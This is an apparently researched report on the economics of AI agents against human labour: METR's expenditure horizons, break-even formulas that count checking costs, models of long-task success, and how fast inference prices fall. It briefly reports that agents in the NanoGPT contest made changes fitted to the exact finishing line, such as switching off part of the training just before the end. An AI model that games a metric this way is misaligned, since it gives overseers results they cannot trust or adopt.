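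Cheaper experiments would not have raised the expenditure horizons much. Opus 4.8 found a 1.5% speedup, which people could have achieved for $3,750, at $2,500 per 1%. Its horizon was already $3,300, and even free experiments could not have raised it above $3,750. The agent would have had to find more improvements to raise that limit.

Cheaper experiments would increase the money saved. If Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% for $1,000, an employer would have saved $2,750 compared with hiring people for the same result. METR suggests this saving as an alternative measure, which it considers closer to an agent's economic value but harder to estimate.

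The horizons also depend heavily on the human cost, as METR's own sensitivity test shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If counting the contributors' unpaid thinking doubled the human cost to $5,000, the limit for Opus 4.8 would be $7,500 instead of $3,750. The agents would look considerably better, but their improvements would still be small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest.

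The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be good enough to adopt. He rejected several changes as too closely fitted to the exact finishing line, such as switching off part of the training just before the end. Most of the roughly 650 variants GPT-5.5 tried were small adjustments to the same few settings, but it also studied its own training logs and found a better way to load data, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one".

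These results are already old for this field. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic reported Opus 5 wasted less effort on dead ends than its predecessor. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. As of 16 November 2026, METR's list of research notes included no newer expenditure horizons. A few days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so repeating the NanoGPT runs could give quite different results.

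If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will stop being useful, but the cost ratio for a fixed result will still work.

### Cheap on short tasks, expensive on open-ended ones

The newer agents in the NanoGPT runs gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 helped them about as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000. METR estimates that people gained the same amount for every extra dollar, so the second increase would have helped them four times as much as the first. An agent can therefore be far ahead of people at $100 of spending but fall behind them by the time both have spent $10,000.

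METR explains the flattening with what it calls an apple-picking model. Agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. They find most of these quickly, so running the same agent again doesn't double the gain. Earlier work by people uses up fewer of these improvements, because people mostly find ones that agents can't. The March 2026 program already contained at least one improvement produced by AI, which may have left the agents in METR's test with less to find.

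Most of the tasks behind the 3% figure end before this flattening matters. The agent reaches a working answer, stops, and spends nothing more.

Cheap checking also helps. A programming agent can run a set of tests in seconds for almost nothing, see what failed and try again. The NanoGPT agents could also measure their progress automatically, but each measurement was slow and noisy. METR told them to confirm each promising idea with eight training runs. Each run took about 86 seconds on eight chips, so confirming one idea used about one and a half chip-hours.

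Extra attempts are much less useful without an automatic check to pick out the right answer. METR cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems that a model solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts rose 10,000-fold. But without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

Developers can also train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

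METR's November tests included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because the models weren't capable of producing a useful evaluation, their cost per success on that task has no finite value, however cheap the tokens are.

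Larger projects usually mix both kinds of work, and an employer can divide them between agents and people. In the NanoGPT case, the cheapest plan would be to pay for an agent as long as a dollar spent on it buys more speedup than a dollar spent on a person, and then switch to people. People and agents working together might do better still, but METR did not test this, and its earlier research found that AI assistance can sometimes worsen people's performance.

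## Which jobs are worth giving to an expensive system?

The cost ratio covers what an employer spends on tokens, including the tokens for failed attempts. The employer also has to pay someone to check the work, and loses money when a mistake gets past the check. In many jobs these two costs are larger than the token bill.

### The break-even rule

Let c be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the chance that the attempt produces work that passes the check. If attempts are independent, the agent needs 1/p of them on average, and the employer pays c + v each time. The agent is worth using when:

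(c + v) ÷ p + expected loss from undetected errors < what a person costs for the same task

The expected loss is the chance that a mistake gets through, multiplied by the damage it does. People make mistakes too, so only the agent's extra mistakes count.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version that leaves out checking and undetected errors. It divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate and compares the result with an expert's fee. On problems from a difficult mathematics contest, the expected cost of a correct answer was $15.33 when the choice was between a human expert and Llama-3.1-8B, a small, cheap model, and $2.03 when it was between the expert and OpenAI's o3-mini, which costs more per token.

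*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) objects to the way this measure treats repeated attempts. Attempts often aren't independent, as with the third of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every time. But the rule also works for an employer who lets the agent try once and then gives any failed task to a person. That employer always pays c + v, and pays the human cost H as well with probability 1 − p. Ignoring undetected errors, the agent is worth trying when:

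c + v + (1 − p)H < H, which simplifies to (c + v) ÷ p < H

The threshold is the same, and this version requires no assumption about second attempts. It saves less because a person still does some of the work.

### A highly paid job and a low-paid one

Suppose an agent uses $12 of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A colleague on the same wage as that person spends ten minutes checking each result, and 80% pass. One accepted result in 100 contains a serious mistake that a person would not have made. The table shows the calculation for a specialist and an office assistant, using invented figures.

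| | Specialist | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost of the task | $150.00 | $18.00 |
| Tokens per attempt (c) | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Checking per attempt (v) | $25.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost per accepted result, (c + v) ÷ 0.8 | $46.25 | $18.75 |
| Expected loss from undetected errors | 1% of $5,000 = $50.00 | 1% of $100 = $1.00 |
| Total cost of using the agent | $96.25 | $19.75 |

The agent performs equally well on both tasks, but it saves about $54 on the specialist's and loses $1.75 on the assistant's. Checking makes up two thirds of the cost of each attempt at the specialist's task and a fifth at the assistant's, so halving the price of tokens would cut the cost per accepted result by 16% for the specialist's task and 40% for the assistant's.

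The same arithmetic gives a break-even wage. Let w be the hourly wage, k the token cost per hour of human work, and r the checking time as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the task. Leaving out undetected errors, the agent is cheaper when:

(k + r × w) ÷ p < w, or w > k ÷ (p − r)

With the figures in the example, the break-even wage is about $19 an hour. If the agent used $100 of tokens per hour of human work instead of $12, the break-even wage would be about $158, and the high running costs would limit the agent to a few very well-paid professions.

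Checking costs more than tokens once r × w is larger than k, which in the example happens at wages above $72 an hour. If r is as large as p, the agent doesn't save money at any wage. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and needs a check lasting 30% as long as the original task would save nothing even if its tokens were free.

### How much checking does the work need?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. The paper also estimated how much time an expert could save by reviewing a model's drafts and doing the task personally if none was good enough.

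*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworked GDPval's figures for GPT-5. The expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a draft. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If only those drafts are acceptable, the review needed to get one costs 0.27 ÷ 0.39, or 69%, as much as having the expert do the task, before the employer has paid for any tokens. GDPval itself estimated that GPT-5 made experts 1.12 times as fast with one attempt per task and 1.39 times as fast with repeated attempts. OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts left out the time for human review.

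Better models produce more acceptable drafts, but 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to 3.7 times even if every draft were instant and perfect. The real limit may be higher, because experts took those 109 minutes to grade work for the benchmark, and an employer might accept a quicker review.

The best length for a check depends on the error rate and the damage an error does. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error falls steadily with time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and an error that slips through causes 600 minutes of extra work later. If 30% of drafts contain an error, the best length for a check is about 18 minutes. At 3% it is about six minutes, and below about 0.85% checking isn't worthwhile. A model with a tenth of the error rate therefore saves only about 12 minutes of checking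 per draft. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, an employer would have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors.

Employers who trust a model too early may not notice the loss, because the work gets faster. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task because GPT-4 handled it badly, and gave it to consultants. Those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, while those who worked without GPT-4 took 37.7. But only 60% of the GPT-4 users got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those working alone. From these figures, Lijo calculated that GPT-4 was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer cost less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

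An AI reviewer costs less than a human one but, like a human, can miss errors when it expects them to be rare. Lijo had a Claude model check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model caught every wrong figure. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small test of one model with planted errors, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

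METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, but METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because they require high reliability and the results are hard to check.

### Stakenborg's model of long tasks

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it may be worth using for an hour's work but not for a week's. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, estimated where the limit lies. Her model uses Ord's earlier suggestion that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of human work it attempts, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each hour. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% time horizon of T:

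success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

expected attempts per success = 2^(t/T)

With a horizon of five hours, the agent completes half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and one in 256 forty-hour tasks. The cost of using a human rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the expected number of attempts the agent needs rises exponentially, so at some length the agent must become more expensive than the human.

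Stakenborg assumed a five-hour horizon, 80 steps per hour of human work at 22 cents a step, and a human cost of $150 an hour. Her results include a small allowance for oversight:

| Length of task | Expected attempts | Agent's cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

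Cheaper tokens would barely change this limit. The price per step would have to fall about 40-fold for the agent to break even on a 40-hour task. Lengthening the horizon from five hours to 15 would also let it break even.

Stakenborg soon revised the model, after Ord commented that its constant failure rate was probably wrong. Hamilton (2026) had reanalysed METR's data using a curve that lets the chance of failure change as a task goes on. It adds one number, κ:

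expected attempts per success = 2^((t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the original model. If κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the finding and concluded that agents do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. For example, an agent with a five-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7 would complete 5% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 0.4% under the original model, and 80% of one-hour tasks, compared with 87%.

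The revised model also includes the cost of having a person check every attempt. The original model included this cost only once per finished task, even if the agent needed hundreds of attempts. In the revised model, each check takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task. For a 40-hour task, checking costs $1,200 per attempt, compared with $704 for tokens.

The next table applies those costs to a 40-hour task that would cost $6,000 in wages. It compares Stakenborg's five-hour horizon with the 27-hour one that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

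| Horizon | Failure rate | Expected attempts | Tokens | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Constant | 256 | $180,000 | $307,000 | $487,000 |
| 5 hours | Falling (κ = 0.7) | 19.5 | $13,700 | $23,400 | $37,200 |
| 27 hours | Constant | 2.8 | $2,000 | $3,400 | $5,300 |
| 27 hours | Falling (κ = 0.7) | 2.5 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $4,700 |

At five hours, the falling failure rate cuts the cost by more than 90%, but the agent still costs six times as much as a person. At 27 hours, it is slightly cheaper than a person whichever curve is right. Stakenborg's revision assumed that horizons would double every seven months and projected that week-long tasks would break even around April 2027, but they may have done so earlier.

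The result depends on the 27-hour horizon being roughly correct. If the true horizon is 12 hours, the low end of the plausible range, the total cost is between $9,500 and $19,200, and the person is still cheaper. Checking makes up 63% of the total cost in every row, so the agent would not be worthwhile in the five-hour rows even if tokens were free.

### Do agents correct their own mistakes?

One would expect a falling failure rate if agents caught some of their own errors. A programming agent that runs tests after each change effectively splits a long task into short ones, each followed by a check. Stakenborg notes that her model leaves out this kind of feedback. It also leaves out the value of a failed attempt that a person can finish faster than they could do the task from scratch.

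But the failure rate would also fall even if agents never corrected their mistakes, as long as some tasks were harder for them than others of the same length. Agents would fail early on the hard tasks, so the attempts that lasted longer would mostly be on easy ones. GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length suggest this accounts for at least part of the pattern. If this is the main explanation, trying again after a failure will help much less than the formula implies, and an employer should give the task to a person sooner.

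People also do some of the correcting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's research staff had given to agents. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. For tasks like these, v has to include the cost of steering the agent as well as the final check.

### An earlier estimate for computer vision

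Before agents could do much office work, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a break-even test to the whole US economy in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images. From a government database of occupations, they identified 420 tasks it might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They surveyed people familiar with the jobs about how accurate the work had to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. They compared that cost with the pay of the workers the system would replace.

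Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Automating them was worthwhile for only 23% of that pay, mostly because few firms had enough of the same work to justify building a system. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The engineering alone would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year in maintenance, or about $600,000 a year over five years. A firm would need about 200 bakers at those wages for the savings to cover the engineering cost.

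Running the system cost at most about 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaced. Even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 49% of the pay.

A frontier model has almost the opposite cost structure. Its developer has already paid to build it, and a bakery can buy a few dollars' worth of tokens, but each hour of work costs far more than 40 cents. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs a language model can fill. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the two technologies are alike enough to have similar economic effects, because firms still have to adapt a general system to their own business. This is plausible when an agent needs access to a company's records or has to follow its procedures, but less so for tasks an employee can describe in a prompt.

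### What later studies find

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the vision study by allowing firms to automate part of a task. It found that automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks when each firm built its own system, and for much more when many firms shared one. The models differ, so the drop from 23% to 11% does not mean that automation became less attractive.

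Partial automation was often the cheapest choice. Moderate accuracy costs relatively little, but the cost rises steeply as a system approaches perfection. Many firms would therefore do best to stop improving the system before that point and have people handle the rest. Li and colleagues argue that the same applies to language models, which also improve more slowly as developers spend more. They did not measure this, however, and the costs they count are again mainly for development.

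Studies that test language models directly find low running costs, in line with METR's data on software tasks. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.5%, at an average cost of less than 25 cents per task, a fraction of what people typically earn for similar work in online experiments. Another Gemini model reached 78% for 3 cents per task.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) compared agents with people on longer, complex assignments in office software, and took marks off for unwanted changes as well as for missing requirements. All the agents cost much less than the people, and most were faster, but they scored considerably lower. A cheaper model wouldn't help an employer who needs human-quality work on such tasks, because the obstacle is capability.

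### When can a costly system win anyway?

High wages are the simplest reason to use an expensive agent, since they raise the human cost without raising the price of tokens. An agent can also be worth more than the wages it saves. If it provides an extra benefit worth b, the rule becomes:

(c + v) ÷ p + expected loss from undetected errors < human cost + b

Speed is one such benefit. Suppose a fault shuts down an online shop, costing the owner $5,000 an hour in lost sales. An engineer paid $150 an hour could fix it in two hours, while an agent and its reviewer could fix it in 30 minutes. The engineer would cost only $300, but the faster repair would save $7,500 in sales, so the owner could pay many times the engineer's wage for the agent and still save money. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge double for their fast modes because some customers are in this position.

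Scale and long hours matter when there is more work than the staff can do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's own users regularly had agents do more than 60 hours of work a day, by running several in parallel. But if each of those hours needed ten minutes of checking, one person would have more than ten hours of checking to do each day. An employer can only benefit fully from this scale if the checks are short or automatic.

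An agent may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* gives the example of a business that fixes a process that used to take too much specialist time. OpenAI profits when customers find more uses for its models, but the reasoning is sound. If a repair is worth $2,000 to the business and a specialist would charge $5,000, the business won't hire the specialist. An agent that does the repair for $1,000 leaves the business $1,000 better off without replacing anyone.

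If no person could produce the result at any price, there is no human cost to compare, so the employer should ask whether the result is worth more than the tokens and checking cost. A drug company, for example, might pay far more than a chemist's salary for an agent that found a treatment its chemists could not. Estimating p is hard because nobody has done the task before and most attempts may produce nothing.

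### What employers spent in 2026

A research team can spend more on equipment than on salaries even if the equipment has not replaced anyone, so employers' accounts of high compute spending do not necessarily contradict the finding that AI costs a few percent as much as a person. Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that his team spent far more on compute than on staff. His team works on deep learning, so much of its compute probably goes on training models and running experiments, as in METR's NanoGPT runs.

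Rogelberg cites the vision study's 23% figure in support of such executives. But that study found building a system to be the main expense, while Catanzaro was describing a team's compute bill.

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after setting up leaderboards to encourage employees to use them. Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had become popular faster than the company expected. Both companies underestimated how much their staff would use the tools, but we can't judge from that whether the work was worth the money. A leaderboard may encourage people to use tokens on work that nobody needs.

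Epoch AI cites claims that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. It estimates that Meta's usage comes to about one million output tokens per employee per day. At the prices Epoch AI used for Apple, those tokens and the accompanying input would cost about $60, though Meta may pay less.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August, the median researcher in its own research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The table compares these amounts with $1,200, the cost of an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR used.

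| Employer and group | Tokens per person per day | Compared with $1,200 of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, average employee | about $60 | 5% |
| Apple, limit for some engineers | $300 | 25% |
| OpenAI, median researcher | over $600 | over half |
| OpenAI, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | nearly six times |

The tokens probably cost OpenAI less than this to supply, and the company may also pay its researchers much more than $150 an hour.

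An employer can spend more per employee and still pay less for each finished task. Suppose an engineer who costs $1,200 a day finishes two tasks a day without AI, at $600 each. With $600 of tokens a day, the engineer finishes six. The employer now spends $1,800 a day, but each task costs $300. If the engineer finished only three tasks, each would still cost $600, and the employer would gain only speed.

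In general, output has to rise by a larger percentage than total spending. Someone who is paid $1,200 a day and uses $600 of tokens a day must produce more than 1.5 times as much as before. Someone with the same pay who uses $7,000 of tokens a day must produce more than 6.8 times as much, or something more valuable.

OpenAI's data do not show whether its researchers reached those levels. Its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but this measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they finished. Researchers also contributed code faster and ran more experiments. OpenAI cautions that such measures are hard to interpret, because the tasks agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort and may slow the rest of their work.

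## How long does a system stay expensive?

An AI system that costs more than a person today may have a cheaper rival within a year, even if its developer never changes the price. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any model offers a set level of performance on a given date. It has fallen quickly for as long as anyone has measured it.

The price of the best available performance can rise even while the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. For example, suppose the price of inference falls to a tenth, but beating the old record takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then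 costs ten times as much as the old one did, while the old score can be reached for a tenth of its former price.

Employers can therefore expect their bills to fall if last year's performance is enough for their work, but not necessarily if they always need the best model.

### How fast does the fixed-capability price fall?

Epoch AI reported that the price per token for an equivalent level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It used well-known models' scores on six benchmarks as thresholds and recorded the price of the cheapest model above each one. Depending on the threshold, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The table uses Epoch AI's data to track the price at one threshold, GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

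| Date | Cheapest model so far | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

In Epoch AI's fitted trend for this threshold, prices fall 40-fold each year. Actual prices fell in steps, dropping 12-fold in one month and then barely changing for the last seven months. The threshold is also low, since guessing would score 25% on questions with four options.

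The 900-fold figure deserves less weight. It appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions. The fitted price fell about 53-fold in seven months, or roughly 900-fold a year, but the fit uses only four models. Epoch AI also warns that the fastest falls were recent and may not persist.

A price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model had used by the lowest available prices, which they recovered from archived web pages. After dropping every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, they fitted a trend in cost over time, holding the score constant.

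| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The software figure matters most for agents and is the least certain. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a small price rise. The rate also depends on the score. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

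Work from 2026 has not settled how fast prices fall. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, an average of nearly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years within the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years within the middle tier, which works out to yearly falls of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. But these tier rates leave out most of the improvement, because the models in a tier also become more capable, and today's cheap models do far more than those of 2023.

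Token counts can fall quickly too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, compares two models that each scored about 27% on the same set of university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed a similar number, how much more a unit of compute can do each year on a fixed set of tasks, and found that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. For a recent capability, the best starting point is probably that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens and use many more models than Epoch AI did. Applying that range to an agent's work is closer to a guess.

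### What makes the price fall?

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models on their own. Any company can host such a model, so rival hosts push its price towards the cost of the chips, and a fall in that price mostly reflects better technology. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year. Whatever remains counts as algorithmic progress, and the gap between all models and open ones gives a rough measure of competition. The factors in each column multiply to give the total:

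| Cause | Science questions | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is about threefold a year on both benchmarks. The estimate for competition is much less certain, because the intervals for open models and for all models overlap.

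"Algorithms" here includes better training data, designs that use only some of the weights for each token, and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). Gundlach and colleagues don't report a separate share for smaller models, but Epoch AI's price table allows a rough estimate for one case. In July 2023, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was a Llama model with 13 billion weights, at 56 cents per million tokens. By September 2024, the cheapest was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, at 8 cents. The price fell sevenfold and the size a little over fourfold. If price is proportional to size, the smaller size accounts for about three quarters of the price drop on a logarithmic scale.

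Better training can also improve a model without changing its size. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 a score of 50 on its index of general ability, 10 points more than the April version of V4 Flash. The two versions have the same architecture and price. The July version also scored 6 points higher than V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model at the time.

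Some of these causes will last longer than others. Competition lowers prices by cutting profit margins, so it can't keep lowering them 2.5-fold every year. If half of the price is margin, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI, competition can at most halve the price. Improvements in chips and algorithms would together still lower prices about 4.6-fold a year, for as long as researchers keep finding them at the same rate.

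### One test, from $4,560 to two cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that are easy for most people but were long hard for AI models. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new case. The best models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December of that year.

The o3 result was extremely expensive. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and used 5.7 billion tokens in total. A cheaper setting with six attempts scored 75.7%. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Nineteen months later, its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) recorded a slightly higher score for two cents a puzzle.

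| Date | Model and setting | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell 228,000-fold, or roughly 2,000-fold a year. From the second row to the last, it fell 1,300-fold, or roughly 90-fold a year. Both rates are far above 5- to 10-fold a year.

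The starting prices explain some of the difference. The expensive setting used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one to score 12 percentage points higher, which is a very inefficient way to raise the score. OpenAI also never sold the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested, and the costs are estimates based on the later price of another model, o3-pro. Other solvers at the time were cheaper than o3. A large combination of low-compute programs from a public contest had already scored 81% on a separate private set of puzzles, though those programs could do nothing else. The 90-fold rate is the more useful of the two, but it still comes from a test that developers were trying to beat, and OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles.

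By the time the first test was cheap to run, ARC Prize had a harder one, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put the cost of GPT-5.6's full run in July 2026 at close to $20,000, with a score of 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% at a similar cost, about $19,000.

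GPT-6 Astra was still expensive compared with people. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The money spent on GPT-6 Astra's best run would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, many more than the test contains.

Better software also made the same model cheaper to run. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 when it could carry forward only its own written notes. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, it scored 98.6% for $17,332.

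### The waiting time

Suppose a system arrives with a cost ratio of R, so that it costs R times as much as a person for the same task, and the fixed-capability price then falls by a factor of d each year. If wages stay the same, the cost ratio after t years is:

cost ratio = R ÷ d^t

The system and the person cost the same when this equals 1, so that d^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

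waiting time in years = ln R ÷ ln d

| Yearly fall in price (d) | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (lowest band of science scores) | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 (roughly algorithms alone) | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 31 (highest band of science scores) | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |

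The time a system takes to reach cost parity with a person grows much more slowly than its starting cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, a system that starts at 100 times the cost of a person takes two years to reach parity, only a year longer than one that starts at ten times. If costs fall threefold each year instead, every wait roughly doubles.

An employer pays for more than tokens, and the other costs don't fall when token prices do. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and needs a check lasting a sixth as long as the task, $100 of tokens per hour of human work gave a break-even wage of about $158. For the agent to be cheaper than an office assistant on $18 an hour, the token cost has to fall below $11.40. That takes about 11 months at d = 10 and two years at d = 3. The simple formula, which counts only token costs (R = 100 ÷ 18), gives about nine months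 and 19 months.

### When does the formula fail?

The formula assumes that the price falls at a steady rate. For o3's expensive ARC-AGI-1 result, a cost ratio of 912 and a 2,000-fold annual fall give parity after about 11 months, in November 2025. But that rate comes from only two dates, and the price could have crossed the $5 mark months earlier or later. In Epoch AI's GPT-4 series, an employer who needed a price of $1 would have found no models at that price in February 2024 and two by May.

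It also assumes that d stays the same as a capability ages. The difference between the highest and lowest bands of science scores suggests that prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Suppose a system starts at 100 times the human cost, and its price falls 31-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold a year after that. It would then take 3.2 years to match the human cost, compared with 1.3 years if the first year's rate continued. A chip shortage could slow the fall further or temporarily reverse it.

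A more serious problem is that a cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark but not on the job. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, both from autumn 2026, with identical scores of 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the second, harder set of puzzles, they scored 83.9% and 81.7%. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Someone tracking the price of Sonnet 5.5's abilities on the first two tests would have concluded that Inkling 2 Small was a substitute, but it wasn't one for unfamiliar multi-step work. For an employer, the relevant d is the rate at which the price of getting the job done falls, which may be much slower than the published rates.

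### Why the best performance can cost more each year

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rising cost of record scores to longer reasoning and larger models. When they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. The adjustment made much less difference in mathematics and software. They suggest that developers had improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. Their range of 3 to 18 for the yearly rise in frontier costs is rough because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark.

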